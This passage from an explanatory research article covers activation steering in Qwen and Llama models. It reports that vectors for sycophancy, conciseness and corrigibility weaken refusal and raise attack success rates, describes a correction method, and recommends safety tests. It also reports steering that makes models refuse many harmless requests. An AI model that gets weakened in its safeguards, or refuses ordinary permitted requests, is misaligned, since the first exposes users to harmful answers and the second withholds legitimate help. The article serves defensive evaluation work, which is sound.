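The original vector weakens refusal in one direction and strengthens it in the other, as the overlap explanation predicts. The corrected vector made harmful answers rarer in both directions, whereas removing only the part responsible should have brought both changes close to zero. This is probably because the training rewards refusing more often than the unsteered model does and uses both positive and negative coefficients. So the method can offset the damage, but its success doesn't prove that the damage came from one separable component.

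#### How much of the steering effect remains

On written answers, the corrected vectors had on average 105 per cent of the original effect in Qwen 7B, 113 per cent in Llama and 88 per cent in Qwen 14B. Where the figure exceeds 100 per cent, Li and Kasneci suggest that the removed part had been working against the intended effect. Stretching could also contribute, since it strengthens the part that remains. In the two-dimensional example, it increases the second number from 4 to 5.

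The limit on $L_{\text{effect}}$ sets a trade-off between preserving the intended effect and improving safety. For power-seeking in Qwen 14B, the original vector raised the trait score by 1.64 points out of 10. A tight limit kept 1.52 points of this increase, while a loose one kept only 0.65 and improved safety slightly more.

False refusals on XSTest stayed low, at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. Keeping them low required the limit on false refusals, since without it the corrigibility vector in Llama raised them by 13.2 points.

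Li and Kasneci also corrected a sycophancy vector and a conciseness vector in Qwen 7B. Before correction, the sycophancy vector raised the attack success rate by 10.6 percentage points but raised sycophancy by only 0.05 points out of 10. The conciseness vector raised the attack success rate by 8 percentage points. After correction, attacks succeeded less often with either vector than without steering, and replies under the conciseness vector were as short as before.

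Li and Kasneci both worked on the study that identified the problem. The remedy would be more convincing if another group tested it on more traits and larger models.

### Tests that a steering result should include

A researcher who steers a model to be more concise would normally check that its replies are shorter and still fluent. Those checks would not reveal whether steering had also weakened refusal. Detecting that requires testing both the steered and unsteered models on harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, and comparing the results.

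Refusal tests should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Li and colleagues' study, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made Qwen models answer fewer harmful requests but also refuse many more harmless ones. Sycophancy tests should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Reasoning tests should let the model write out its working, since a single-letter answer may not reveal damage to longer answers.

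Evaluations should report the direction of the change and the worst case for each behaviour, because an average can hide a failure like the one with the corrigibility vector. Testing random vectors of the same length would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all, rather than from the particular vector. Testing a prompt that asks for the same behaviour would show whether steering causes more side effects than prompting.

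Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the exact configuration a developer plans to release, and retesting it whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. Tang and colleagues' audit of preventative steering suggests that developers should also test models steered only during training, since their refusals can change even though the vector is no longer in use.
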